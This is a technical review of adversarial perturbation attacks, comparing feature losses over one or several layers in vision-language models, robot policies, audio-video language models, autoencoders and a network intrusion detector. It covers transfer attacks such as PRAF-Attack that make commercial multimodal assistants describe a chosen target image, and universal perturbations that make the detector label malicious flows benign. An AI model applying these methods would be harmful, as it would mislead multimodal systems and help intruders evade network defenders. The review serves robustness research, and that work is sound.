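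Xu and colleagues tested a similar defence for robots. They fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder so that its output for a patched image matched the original encoder's output for the clean one. A second loss term kept its outputs for clean images close to the original encoder's, so the language model needed no retraining. During training they kept updating the patch and restarted it from random noise every 1,000 steps, which exposed the encoder to many different patches.

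Training the encoder against patches that disrupt its tokens cut the average failure rate under that attack from 100% to 65.8%, while failures without a patch rose only from 25.3% to 26.8%. Failures under attack fell to 39.4% on tasks that test spatial relations, but only to 91.2% on long tasks. One of the earlier attacks, which uses gradients from the whole model, still caused failures in 78.3% of attempts on average, so the training only partly protects against patches that target the robot's movements directly.

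## Losses that combine several layers

An attacker can include several layers in the loss. This takes little extra computing time, because a single forward pass computes every layer's activation. Extra layers could help because the attack no longer depends on one layer that may transfer badly. They could also hurt, because the perturbation budget stays the same and a change that rotates one layer's activation may do nothing useful at another.

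With CLIP encoders, Hu and colleagues got stronger attacks by using all layers than by using either of the two single layers they tried. *VEAttack* and the DINOv2 sweep did severe damage with the last layer alone. Most papers that combine layers don't compare the combination with one good layer. They add or remove several layers at a time, or mix them with several other loss terms, so how to interpret each ablation (a test that removes one part of a method) depends on what it removes.

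### Equal sums over two encoders

Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, assume that the attacker has a public model pretrained on images and text. The victim is a version of this model that someone has fine-tuned for a particular task, changing all its weights. The image part of the attack, called the block-wise similarity attack, minimises

L = Σ cos( e(x), e(x′) ) + Σ cos( m(x, t), m(x′, t) )

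where x′ is the perturbed image and t is the accompanying text. The first sum covers every vector e in every block of the image encoder. The second covers every image token m in every block of the transformer that processes image and text together.

The formula has no weights, so each vector counts equally and a block with more vectors contributes more terms. In a vision transformer, every block has the same number of tokens, so the blocks count equally too. In a standard ResNet, a block in the first group has 64 times as many positions as one in the last group, so it contributes 64 times as many terms. Some later attacks avoid this imbalance by averaging within each block first.

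The attack starts from random noise and takes 40 PGD steps. The budget is 16/255, or 4/255 for tasks where the model locates an object. The table shows how often the attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one. ViLT, BLIP, UniTAB and OFA are models that combine images and text. In NLVR2, the model judges whether a statement about two images is true, and in RefCOCO, it locates a described object. "Best other" is the strongest of three earlier feature attacks, which include the Feature Disruptive Attack.

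| Model and task | Best other | Block-wise attack | Full VLATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 50.36% | 65.20% | 78.05% |
| ViLT, NLVR2 | 35.13% | 52.17% | 66.65% |
| BLIP, VQAv2 | 11.84% | 25.04% | 48.78% |
| UniTAB, RefCOCO | 75.24% | 89.70% | 93.52% |
| OFA, VQAv2 | 40.02% | 54.05% | 78.82% |

The full attack also replaces one word of the text when the image attack fails, and it queries the victim model to check whether it has succeeded. Only the middle two columns compare image perturbations.

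The block-wise attack is stronger than the earlier ones. On image captioning with OFA, it cut the CIDEr score from 145.4 to 2.2, while the best earlier attack cut it to 23.5. Yin and colleagues also tested two CLIP encoders that they had fine-tuned to read house numbers. On the ResNet version, the block-wise attack had almost no advantage, succeeding 84.98% of the time against 84.26% for the best earlier attack. On the vision transformer, both attacks succeeded less often, at 15.74% and 6.36%. The earlier attacks use different losses as well as different layers, so these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of adding layers.

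The ablation removes one whole encoder from the loss. Using both encoders generally worked better than using either one alone. On NLVR2 with ViLT, using only the image encoder worked very poorly because ViLT's "image encoder" is just a linear map applied to each patch. A loss on it ignores all 12 transformer layers, where most of the computation happens.

Yin and colleagues cite this ablation to support their claim that attacking every intermediate layer works better than attacking only the last one. Their argument is reasonable, since fine-tuning can greatly change an encoder's final output. It would also fit Pulfer and colleagues' finding that retraining all of an encoder's weights removes most of the effect of a last-layer attack. But the ablation removes an encoder entirely and doesn't include a version that attacks only the last layer, so it doesn't compare the two approaches directly.

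### Averages over a language model's layers

When the victim contains a language model, the attacker can also include the language model's layers in the loss. Papers usually call these layers' activations hidden states.

Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, train universal perturbations for models that take several images in one prompt. The attacker adds two perturbations to two of the images and leaves the others clean. One of the five loss terms is

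L_hidden = (1/L) · Σ cos( z_l(x), z_l(x′) )

with the sum running over the L layers of the language model. Here z_l is the hidden state at layer l, averaged over the layer's attention heads, the parallel units that exchange information between tokens. Averaging the heads before taking the cosine has a drawback. If a perturbation moves one head's output by (1, 0) and another's by (−1, 0), the average stays the same and the loss registers no change.

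They trained the perturbations on Mantis-CLIP, using 17,000 prompts and a budget of 12/255. The table shows success rates on that model as they added the terms one by one. All three benchmarks include questions about several images.

| Loss | Mantis-Eval | NLVR2 | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the probability of the correct answer | 59.55% | 30.66% | 64.68% |
| + hidden-state cosine | 63.68% | 36.55% | 69.68% |
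| + change the attention weights | 68.66% | 44.35% | 74.34% |
| + draw attention to the perturbed images | 71.88% | 50.47% | 80.86% |
| + weaken the link between images and their numbers | 73.43% | 52.73% | 84.46% |

The hidden-state term helps modestly. Adding it to the first term raised the success rate in all 30 combinations of six models and five benchmarks, by 1.9 to 10.2 points and about 4.5 on average. For Mantis-CLIP, removing it from the four-term loss lowered the success rate by 4.0 points on Mantis-Eval, 2.4 on NLVR2 and 3.0 on BLINK.

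The 30-out-of-30 result is limited evidence because Ishmam and colleagues trained on one model and reused the perturbations on the others, so all 30 comparisons may come from a single pair of training runs. Mantis-Eval also has only 217 questions, so a 4-point difference there is about nine questions. Ishmam and colleagues don't report results for the hidden-state term alone or compare the average over all layers with a loss on one layer.

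*SoundBreak* does test such a term by itself. Its main victim is VideoLLaMA2, which answers questions about videos using sound, pictures and text. The attacker changes only the sound, by training one ten-second perturbation and repeating it for as long as the recording lasts. The hidden-state loss is

L_hidden = (1/L) · Σ_l (1/N) · Σ_i cos( h_l,i(x), h_l,i(x′) )

for N token positions and L = 28 language-model layers. Unlike the term in *LAMP*, it takes a separate cosine at each position. The paper compares it with the cosine on the audio encoder's output, which is a loss on a single layer, and with a combination of six terms: these two, a loss on the correct answer, and three losses on attention. All the perturbations below came from training on AVQA, a set of questions about everyday videos. Music-AVQA covers musical performances, and AVSD asks for written summaries.

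| Loss | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10.27% | 10.74% | 50.43% |
| Hidden states, all 28 layers | 15.13% | 10.28% | 41.53% |
| Audio encoder output | 89.12% | 12.92% | 57.03% |
| All six terms | 96.03% | 13.80% | 59.48% |

On AVQA, attacks trained with a loss on one well-chosen layer succeeded 89% of the time, while those trained with a hidden-state loss averaged over 28 layers succeeded 15% of the time. When the training data was Music-AVQA, the hidden-state loss succeeded on 55.32% of that dataset's questions and the encoder loss on 89.07%.

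Combining all six terms added about 7 points on AVQA. Without a version that leaves out only the hidden-state term, it's impossible to tell whether that term contributed. The combined perturbation was also considerably louder than the one trained with the encoder loss. Its signal-to-noise ratio was −6.2 decibels, so it had about four times the power of the original sound. For the encoder loss, the ratio was −1.8 decibels, or about one and a half times the power. Part of the gain could come from using more of the perturbation budget.

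A second experiment splits the language model into three groups of layers:

| Layers in the hidden-state loss | Success on AVQA |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 32.85% |
| 11–18 | 2.90% |
| 19–28 | 2.62% |
| All | 15.13% |

With the hidden-state loss, adding the later 18 layers to the first 10 cut the success rate by more than half. With the loss that draws attention to the sound, the rate rose from 39.75% for the best group of layers to 56.21% for all layers, while with the loss on attention to the video it fell from 27.92% to 18.72%. The paper's conclusion that optimising all layers together increases success substantially is therefore true of the sound loss but not of the other two.

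A likely reason the last ten layers fail, despite being closest to the output, is that the loss averages over positions. A language model predicts its next word from the last layer's activation at the final position only. That position supplies just one of the N cosines, so an attacker can lower the average a lot by rotating activations that the model no longer uses. The first ten layers have less of this problem because later layers can still carry information from any position to the final one.

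### When two layers pull in opposite directions

A small example shows how an extra layer can ruin an attack. Suppose the attacker can change two pixels by a and b, each between −1 and 1. The first layer outputs

h₁ = ( 1, 2(a + b), 0.1(a − b) )

The second layer keeps the first entry, discards the second and multiplies the third by ten:

h₂ = ( 1, a − b )

The network predicts class A if the first entry of h₂ is larger than the second, and class B otherwise. On the clean image, h₂ is (1, 0), so the network predicts A.

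The attacker minimises the sum of the two layers' cosines. The gradient is zero at the clean image, so this example starts the attack at a = 0.1 and b = 0. Raising a from there lowers both cosines. Raising b lowers the first layer's cosine (derivative −0.376) but increases the second's (+0.098). The derivatives sum to −0.278, so the attacker raises b as well. Signed steps of 0.1 then take both pixels to 1. If the attacker uses the second layer alone, a goes to 1 and b to −1.

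| Attack | a, b | h₁ | h₂ | Cosines | Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 2 | A |
| Both layers | 1, 1 | (1, 4, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.24 and 1 | 1.24 | A |
| Second layer only | 1, −1 | (1, 0, 0.2) | (1, 2) | 0.98 and 0.45 | 1.43 | B |

The two-layer attack reaches a lower total loss than the single-layer attack, but only the single-layer attack changes the prediction. The two-layer attack turns the first layer's activation by 76°, but entirely in a direction that has no effect on the second layer's output.

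Giving the second layer four times the weight would fix this attack, because 4 × 0.098 is more than 0.376. In a real network, the attacker doesn't know the right factor in advance and can't find it by comparing the total losses of different attacks, because changing the weights changes what the total measures.

Real gradients may not conflict this directly. Ishmam and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of one loss term and that of the remaining terms. It was 0.0032 for the term that draws attention to the perturbed images and 0.0021 for the term on image numbers. They take this as a sign that the terms barely interfere. These values are close to what two random directions would give in a space with as many dimensions as one of their perturbations (336 × 336 pixels in three colours), where the cosine is typically about 0.002 in size. The changes that improve one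 term therefore mostly have little effect on the others, but they still use up part of a limited perturbation budget. Measuring the similarity between the gradients of individual layers' cosine losses would be more useful here, because it would show whether the layers in a sum conflict.

### Weights that favour later layers

*HQA-VLAttack* argues that layers contribute unequally. To measure a layer's importance, it runs an image through the surrogate's encoder with and without that layer and compares the two outputs by cosine similarity. Skipping a later layer changes the output more.

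Using these measurements directly as weights would concentrate the loss on the last few layers. The paper warns that this could overfit the surrogate, because models trained in different ways differ most in their top layers. It therefore uses a quantity that rises more gradually with depth, the similarity between the class token c at layer l and the class token at the top:

w_l = cos( c_l, c_top )

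The loss is then

L = Σ_l w_l · (1/D) · Σ_j cos( h_l,j(x), h_l,j(x′) )

with D tokens per layer. The attacker computes the weights afresh for each clean image and needs no labels. The top layer always has a weight of 1. If the class tokens at three layers had similarities of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 to the top one, those layers would get 19%, 33% and 48% of the total weight.

The skipping test measures how much each layer matters to the surrogate's own output, not how well an attack on that layer transfers. The test also favors late layers, because few layers remain after them to make up for their absence. A layer's weight alone doesn't determine its share of the gradient. In the two-pixel example, both layers had a weight of 1, but the first layer's pull on b was almost four times as strong as the second's.

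The weighted loss produces only a starting image. A second stage moves that image away from its matching captions and towards captions of other images, and the attack also changes a word of the text. With a pixel budget of 2/255, the whole procedure transfers between models much better than earlier attacks. When developed on ALBEF, a model that matches images with captions, the attack kept the similar model TCL from ranking a correct caption first for 73.0% of images, compared with 49.7% for the best earlier attack.

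The ablation used the same pair of models. Setting all the weights to 1 lowered the success rate, as did removing any other component. This supports moderate weighting over an equal sum, but only for one surrogate and one victim. The ablation doesn't test the warning about overfitting, which would require the steeper weights from the skipping test, and it doesn't include a version with only the best layer.

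### A shorter path for the gradient

Another reason to include earlier layers is that the gradient of a loss at the last layer has to pass back through every earlier layer to reach the pixels, and some of them may shrink it.

*ALMA* (Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2025) studies losses that combine several layers of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the Jacobian of each layer it passes through. A layer's condition number, κ, is the most that its Jacobian can stretch any direction divided by the least. A layer with a large κ is called ill-conditioned.

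If a layer multiplies its two inputs by 100 and by 0.01, its condition number κ is 10,000, and a gradient of (1, 1) at its output becomes (100, 0.01) at its input. An attacker following this gradient practically ignores the second input. The gradient of a loss computed before the layer doesn't pass through it, so the attacker takes both inputs into account.

But the layer scales the forward signal in the same way. Changing the second input by 1 changes the output by only 0.01, so the attacker loses almost nothing by ignoring it. The argument for an earlier loss depends on the network being nonlinear. For instance, a ReLU whose input is −0.5 outputs zero and passes no gradient back. A loss on an earlier layer may happen to push that input above zero, after which the later layers respond to it. Ramanaik and colleagues make a similar point in their proof, where the larger change in the hidden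 layer becomes useful once the perturbation leaves the ill-conditioned region.

Their attack maximises

D_out · ( w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … )

where D_out is the distance between the clean and perturbed reconstructions and D_k is the distance between the activations at layer k. The attacker can choose the distance measure, and cosine distance is one of four that they tested. The weights are

w_k = (K − κ_k) / ( (n − 1) · K )

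for n layers whose condition numbers add up to K. If three layers have condition numbers of 2, 3 and 95, their weights are 0.49, 0.485 and 0.025. No weight can exceed 1/(n − 1), so in a deep network most layers get nearly the same weight. The rule mainly turns down the one or two layers with by far the worst conditioning.

The attack's theoretical guarantee assumes that at least one layer passes on a useful gradient and that the other layers don't cancel it. The two-pixel example shows what can happen when the other layers do cancel it.

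The experiments used universal perturbations trained for four autoencoders and measured how far the reconstructions moved. The attacks on NVAE and DiffAE targeted only the encoder half, to save computing time. The table gives the best result for each method over the four distance measures.

| Autoencoder | Best earlier attack | ALMA | Increase | Best measure for ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 9.08 | 12.75 | 40% | Euclidean |
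| TC-VAE | 9.61 | 11.61 | 21% | Euclidean |
| NVAE | 35.64 | 60.10 | 69% | Wasserstein |
| DiffAE | 89.04 | 99.94 | 12% | Cosine |

Using several layers helped on all four models. The gain was largest on NVAE, which has many ill-conditioned layers, as the theory predicts. DiffAE fits the theory less well because it had the smallest gain, even though its last encoder layer is very ill-conditioned and most of the others are not, which is when moving the loss to earlier layers should help most. The earlier attack on NVAE already used several layers, since it disturbed every compressed representation in that model's hierarchy.

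Cosine distance was the best measure only on DiffAE, perhaps because of the task. An autoencoder has to reproduce an image's brightness and contrast, so changing the length of an activation can damage its output, whereas the same change may not affect a classifier's output. The main comparison has no version of ALMA with equal weights, so the gains could come from adding layers, from the weights based on condition numbers, or from both.

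### Choosing layers by their gradients

Instead of weighting every layer, the attacker can select a few. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, choose intermediate layers whose gradients agree with the final layer's. Their attack, PRAF-Attack, pulls the image's activations towards those of a target image, so that the victim describes the target image instead. It selects layers as follows:

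1. At the clean image, compute the gradient that would bring the final class token closer to the target's, averaged over several surrogate encoders.
2. For each intermediate layer of each surrogate, average the patch tokens into one vector and compute the gradient that would bring this vector closer to the target's.
3. Score each layer by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the final layer's.
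4. Rank the layers and keep those ranked first, third and fifth.

The loss then combines the final class tokens with the class and patch tokens of the selected layers. At each selected layer, it uses only the 60% of patch tokens that are already most similar to the target's.

This rule addresses the conflict in the two-pixel example. At the starting point, the two layers' gradients have a cosine similarity of almost zero, because they have the same sign on one pixel and opposite signs on the other. An attacker who ranked layers by gradient similarity to the second layer would rank the first one low and probably leave it out.

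The researchers used five surrogates, including three CLIP encoders and DINOv2, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. They counted an attack as successful if another language model scored the similarity between the victim's descriptions of the perturbed and target images above 0.5. The ablation used 100 image pairs.

| Victim | Full attack | Without layer selection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92% | 77% |
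| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 36% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 76% | 51% |
| Claude-4.6 | 76% | 60% |
| Average | 81.4% | 62.8% |

Removing the layer selection lowered the average more than removing either of the attack's other two components, which left averages of 77.6% and 76.2%. With 100 pairs, the 4-point difference on LLaVA could be chance, but the 33-point difference on GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance. PRAF-Attack is only slightly slower than the simpler attack it builds on, taking 109 seconds per image compared with 105.

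This is the best evidence in these papers that intermediate layers improve transfer between models, but it is weaker evidence for the ranking. Layers ranked first, third and fifth worked better than the top three, and better than no intermediate layers. So the layers that agree most closely with the final layer aren't the best choice for the attacker. A layer whose gradient nearly matches the final layer's adds little, and neighbouring layers tend to duplicate each other. Three layers chosen at random, but spaced equally far apart, would be a good control for how much the gradient scores contribute.

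The selection rule also wouldn't work unchanged with the ordinary cosine loss, because its gradient is zero at the clean image, leaving the attacker nothing to compare. Adding a little noise to the image first would help, but the scores would then depend on the noise, so the attacker would need to average them over several random starts.

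## A test on network intrusion detection

Nearly all the attacks described so far change images, where an attacker can alter each pixel without affecting the others. But measurements of network traffic depend on each other. For instance, if a connection carries more packets in the same time, its packet rate also rises. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested FG-UAP's cosine loss on such data in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. It did about half as well as the best loss they tested.

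The attack targets an intrusion detection system, which monitors a network and labels each connection, or "flow", as benign or malicious. The attacker wants a universal perturbation that makes the system label malicious flows as benign.

### The detector and its data

The detector takes 76 numbers describing a flow and passes them through four fully connected layers, each with 64 units and ReLU activations. It outputs a score for each of the two classes. The last-layer feature is the output of layer 4.

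Zhang and colleagues trained the detector by reinforcement learning, in which the network chose a label and received a reward that depended on whether the label was correct. Reinforcement learning usually also counts rewards from later decisions, but they weighted the next step's value by only 0.001, so in practice the detector is an ordinary classifier. They trained ten detectors and attacked the one with accuracy closest to the median, which was 99.78% on test flows.

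The flows come from two days of CICIDS2018, a collection of simulated traffic. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, the attacks on those days were a botnet attack and two denial-of-service attacks, Hulk and SlowHTTPTest. Half of the 607,498 training flows are malicious, compared with 38% of the 388,360 test flows.

High accuracy is easy to reach on this dataset. In *Pillars of Sand*, Engelen, Flood and colleagues examined it and four other datasets and found almost no overlap between benign traffic and nearly every type of attack. A network that compares pairs of flows needed only about 200 examples to exceed 95% accuracy on almost all attack types. *NetSentry* (2022) reports that the SlowHTTPTest traffic was recorded incorrectly and contains only packets that request or abort a connection.

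### Which features may change

The attacker may change five features directly: the number of packets in each direction, the total bytes in each direction, and the duration. Zhang and colleagues recalculate eight others from these by formula. The remaining 63 stay fixed.

FKIE-CAD's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018*, a summary of the dataset, includes a sample flow in which one side sends 14 packets and the other 7, with 1,778 bytes in total, over 4.05 seconds. If the attacker added seven empty packets to the first side, that side's rate would rise from 3.46 to 5.19 packets per second, and the average packet size across the whole flow would fall from 84.7 to 63.5 bytes.

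These rules are stricter than those of most earlier attacks on such systems, and they cut the effect of an iterated signed-step attack on individual flows by more than half. They still allow some unrealistic changes. In FKIE-CAD's sample rows, the "subflow" columns exactly repeat the packet and byte totals, but the list of recalculated features omits them. If the detector's 76 inputs include these columns, the changed flow has 21 packets in one column and 14 in its duplicate. The attacker may also change the traffic coming back from the victim. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) keeps the features of that traffic fixed, because an attacker doesn't control how the victim answers.

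The budget also allows large relative changes to small feature values. Zhang and colleagues rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 and allow ε up to 0.04, or 4% of the feature's range. The sample includes one flow that lasts 86.6 seconds and another that lasts 303 microseconds. If durations in the training data cover a similar range, the attacker could lengthen the second flow by about 3.5 seconds, more than ten thousand times its original duration. Zaro applies the budget to logarithms instead, which makes the allowed change roughly proportional to the feature's size. A budget of 0.2 on that scale lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about 1.9.

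### Six losses in one algorithm

Zhang and colleagues train every universal perturbation with the same procedure and change only the loss:

1. Start with δ = 0 and draw 0.1% of the training flows at random, which is about 600.
2. For each flow x, check whether adding δ changes the predicted label. If it does, skip the flow.
3. Otherwise, take one signed gradient step of size ε from the clean flow, changing only the five permitted features.
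4. Add this step to δ and clip the result to the budget.
5. Repeat until δ changes enough labels or the procedure reaches its limit on passes.

The first loss is cross-entropy with "benign" as the target label. Two others apply FG-UAP's cosine loss, one at layer 3 and one at layer 4. Ye and colleagues used only the last-layer feature, so the layer 3 version extends their method. Another two raise the activations in all layers, so that units respond strongly whatever the input. One uses the average activation in each layer, and the other uses the length of each layer's activation vector.

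The sixth is Zhang and colleagues' own correlation loss. It maximises

corr( h(δ), h(x + δ) )

at layer 4, where corr is the Pearson correlation. Apart from the centring, this is the pulling loss that Ye, Qin and colleagues used in *Dominant Patterns*. The idea came from the cross-entropy attack. As ε increased, that attack changed more labels, while the output for x + δ became more like the output for δ and less like the output for x. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried maximising the similarity to δ directly.

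The table gives approximate results at the largest budget, averaged over 80 runs. "Missed attacks" is the share of malicious flows that the detector labels benign.

| Loss | Layer | Missed attacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy towards "benign" | Output | 40% | 85% |
| Cosine loss | 3 | 45% | 82% |
| Cosine loss | 4 | 45% | 82% |
| Raise average activation | All | 75% | 72% |
| Raise activation length | All | 75% | 72% |
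| Correlation loss | 4 | 90% | 65% |

At ε = 0.01, the detector missed about 20% of attacks with each of the six losses. At larger ε, the correlation loss caused more misses than the others, reaching 90% at ε = 0.03, while both cosine losses levelled off from about 0.025. The choice between layers 3 and 4 made little difference.

The accuracy figures also show that all these perturbations mostly moved flows towards "benign", even when the loss had no class term. With 62% of the test flows benign, a detector that misses 45% of attacks and raises no false alarms has an accuracy of 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.55, or about 83%. With the cosine losses, accuracy was about 82%, so they caused very few false alarms. The same calculation gives 66% for the correlation loss, close to the reported 65%.

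### Possible reasons for the weak result

Zhang and colleagues don't test why the cosine loss did poorly, so the explanations below are inferences from their method and results.

The attacker needs the flows to be classified as "benign", but the cosine loss doesn't specify a class. This can't be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy does specify "benign" and did no better, and the three strongest losses don't specify a class either.

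A more promising version of this idea is that the two classes may pull the perturbation in opposite directions. Moving away from the clean activation may push a malicious flow towards "benign" and a benign flow towards "malicious", and half of the training flows are benign. The procedure could make this worse, because it skips malicious flows once they pass as benign but keeps using benign flows whose label hasn't changed. The activation-raising losses and the correlation loss have a more similar objective for all flows. Training the perturbation with the cosine loss on malicious flows alone would be a simple test.

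The correlation loss may also have benefited from its reference. It pulls the detector's response to every flow towards its response to δ alone, which is a nearly empty flow. If the detector labels that flow benign, the loss is in effect pulling every flow towards the class the attacker wants. This would help less on ImageNet, where any wrong class counts as a success and where Zhang, Benz and colleagues mostly got better results by pushing responses away from a reference than by pulling them towards one.

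Having only two classes may weaken the link between the angle and the label. Under ideal neural collapse, the two centred class means point in opposite directions, so a feature must turn 90° before its label changes, compared with about 45° when there are 1,000 classes. The prediction also depends only on the difference between two scores, so only one direction in the 64-dimensional last-layer feature matters, and the cosine loss doesn't favour it. But the activation-raising losses don't favour it either, so this doesn't explain why they did better.

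The small number of changeable features limits the perturbations that any loss can produce. In the published procedure, each step adds ε to a feature, subtracts ε from it, or leaves it unchanged. After clipping, each of the five entries of δ is therefore −ε, 0 or ε, so there are only 3⁵ = 243 possible perturbations for a given budget (ignoring any adjustment to keep features in their valid ranges). An attacker could try them all. Training with the correlation loss produced one that hid about 90% of attacks, so training with the cosine loss missed a strong perturbation that was available.

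Attacks that made a separate perturbation for each flow also failed to find the correlation loss's perturbation. Using cross-entropy, they made the detector miss only about 40% of malicious flows at the largest budget, while adding the correlation loss's perturbation to every flow would have made it miss far more. The gradients may be misleading on this detector. For example, changing a flow's duration also changes several rates that are recalculated from it, and a gradient computed only for the duration input leaves out their effect.

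### The gradient at the clean flow

The most serious problem is in step 3. The published procedure computes every gradient at the clean flow, where the gradient of the cosine loss is zero. FG-UAP computes its gradient at x + δ, so it avoids this problem once δ is nonzero.

If the code followed the procedure exactly and the arithmetic were exact, the cosine loss would never change δ. It did have an effect, so the code may compute the gradient at a different point or add noise first, or the signed steps may have magnified rounding error. In that last case, the perturbation would be close to random, and the 45% would mostly reflect how the detector responds to random changes in five features. This would also explain why layers 3 and 4 gave the same result. The other losses generally have nonzero gradients at a clean flow.

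A control with random signs would help settle this. Zaro includes one in tests of other detectors, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. Until someone runs this control or checks the code, the similar results for layers 3 and 4 are weak evidence that the layer doesn't matter.

The step size could also have hurt the cosine loss. Unlike FG-UAP, this procedure takes a full step for one flow at a time. In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation loss worked best with steps of ε/10, but they didn't try smaller steps with the cosine losses.

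### How far the result extends

The follow-up tested both cosine losses again on a detector of the same design. It used the same dataset but merged all attack types into one class, limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to between 0.04 and 0.15, and averaged over 150 runs. Both losses were again weaker than the best attack, a new method that looks for perturbations surrounded by a large region of misclassified inputs. Zhang and colleagues also tested two other datasets, a larger network and two other reinforcement-learning methods, but used the correlation loss as the baseline there and left out the cosine losses. The poor results for the cosine losses therefore come from one detector design and one dataset.

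The 80 runs in the first study drew different training flows but attacked the same trained detector, so averaging over them doesn't show whether the ranking of the losses depends on that detector's weights. Repeating the attack on the other nine detectors would have shown this.

The first study also used only three attack types, and Engelen and colleagues found that many attack types in these datasets consist largely of repetitive traffic. If the flows of one type are nearly identical, a perturbation may hide almost all of them at once, so the difference between 45% and 90% could come from hiding one more type. Separate results for each type would show whether this happened.

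One clear counterexample would show that a loss that works very well on ImageNet classifiers won't necessarily work well elsewhere, but whether this study provides one depends on how its code computed the gradient. The study is less informative about the choice of layer, because it compares only two neighbouring layers of a small network. A better test would start from random noise, compute each gradient at x + δ, and try all four layers on several separately trained detectors. Since there are only 243 full-size perturbations, it could also check them all and measure how close the attack on each layer comes to the best possible one.

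## Measured changes in activations, and detection

Several studies have compared clean and perturbed activations layer by layer, which reveals more about an attack's effect inside the network than success rates do. Most of these studies used perturbations made with label losses, so their measurements describe adversarial attacks in general more than attacks that use the cosine loss. The measurements are still useful for choosing a layer, because they indicate where a perturbation's effect grows, and they also indicate what a defender could look for.

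### How much of the image an attack leaves behind

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, asked whether a fooled network's deep features still contain usable information about the original image. They also proposed the Feature Disruptive Attack, which disturbs the activations after every nonlinear step in the network. At each position in a layer, it compares every channel's clean value with the average over all channels at that position. It treats values above the average as support for the current prediction. The attacker then maximises

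log ‖values that started below average‖ − log ‖values that started above average‖

added up over the layers. Suppose a layer has a single position with clean values (4, 3, 1, 0), whose average is 2. The first two values have length 5 and the last two have length 1, so the objective is log(1/5), or −1.6. If a perturbation changes the values to (1, 0, 4, 3), the objective rises to +1.6, and the cosine with the clean values falls to 8/26, or 0.31. Like the cosine loss, this objective needs no labels and ignores the activation's length, but its gradient generally isn't zero at the clean image.

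Ganeshan and colleagues measured the cosine between clean and perturbed activations throughout PNASNet, a large convolutional network, averaging over 1,000 images. Their attack turned the activations much further than PGD did with three label losses, partly because only their attack targets the intermediate layers. The last-layer feature of ResNet-152 is a more interesting comparison. Its cosine can't fall below 0 because the feature has no negative entries.

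| Attack on ResNet-152 | Cosine with clean feature | Fooling rate | New class's rank before attack | Old class's rank after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, margin over the runner-up | 0.63 | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| PGD, away from the predicted class | 0.51 | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| PGD, towards the least likely class | 0.40 | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 0.19 | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

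The cosines come from attacks with a budget of 8/255, and the other columns from attacks with 4/255. The ranks are averages over the fooled images, and rank 1 is the class with the highest score.

The attack that rotated the feature least had the highest fooling rate, but larger rotations went with more drastic mistakes. The margin loss typically moved an image to a class the network had already ranked about fifth, such as a similar breed of dog. The Feature Disruptive Attack typically moved it to a class ranked about 413th and pushed the original class far down the list.

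Ganeshan and colleagues used feature inversion, which searches for an image whose activation matches a given one, to look directly at the information remaining in perturbed activations. Images recovered from PGD's perturbed activations closely resembled those from the clean activations, but images recovered after the Feature Disruptive Attack didn't.

Another test applied perturbations made on an Inception-v3 classifier to a captioning system whose developers had started from that classifier and trained it further. PGD lowered the caption score (CIDEr) from 103.2 to about 48, while the Feature Disruptive Attack lowered it to 4.9, close to the system's score of 2.8 on pure noise. But the cosines at Inception-v3's last-layer feature were almost the same, 0.49 for PGD away from the predicted class and 0.45 for the Feature Disruptive Attack. The cosine at one layer is evidently a poor measure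 of how much useful information remains. The extra training could also explain part of the gap in caption scores, since an attack that disturbs every layer may remain more effective when the weights change.

### When the perturbation outweighs the image

Researchers can also run a universal perturbation through the network without an image. Ye, Qin and colleagues compared the activation for the perturbed image, x + δ, with the activations for the image x alone and the perturbation δ alone at every ReLU layer of VGG19. They measured similarity with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local averages, contrast and patterns in two arrays and is usually applied to photographs.

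In deeper layers, the activation for the perturbed image x + δ was less similar to the activation for the image x and more similar to the activation for the perturbation δ. This trend appeared both for a single randomly chosen image and in the average over 10,000 test images. By the sixteenth ReLU, at the end of the convolutional layers, the activation already mostly reflected the perturbation rather than the image.

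The middle of these curves is the informative part because it shows the change building up over many layers, even though the loss applies only at the logits. The two ends are expected. At the input, δ changes each colour value by at most 10 levels, so x + δ has to look like x. At the logits, the training objective makes the response to x + δ similar to the response to δ.

FG-UAP's objective doesn't include the response to δ, so each perturbed image could in principle move to a different class. Ye and colleagues found that most move to the same class, an effect called label dominance. The table gives the share of perturbed images assigned to the most common predicted class and to the five most common.

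| Network | Most common class | Five most common |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35.18% | 60.64% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.15% | 84.49% |
| VGG16 | 93.32% | 95.95% |
| VGG19 | 93.45% | 94.78% |
| ResNet50 | 51.24% | 91.64% |
| ResNet152 | 86.42% | 93.16% |
| DeiT-Ti | 78.10% | 83.29% |
| DeiT-S | 63.79% | 74.12% |
| DeiT-B | 79.32% | 81.09% |

On clean images, each class would receive about 0.1% of predictions. On perturbed images, each of the nine networks most often predicts the class it assigns to the perturbation alone. This is probably because a single δ has to change the direction of the features of thousands of different images, and the simplest way to do that is to produce a response strong enough to outweigh those features.

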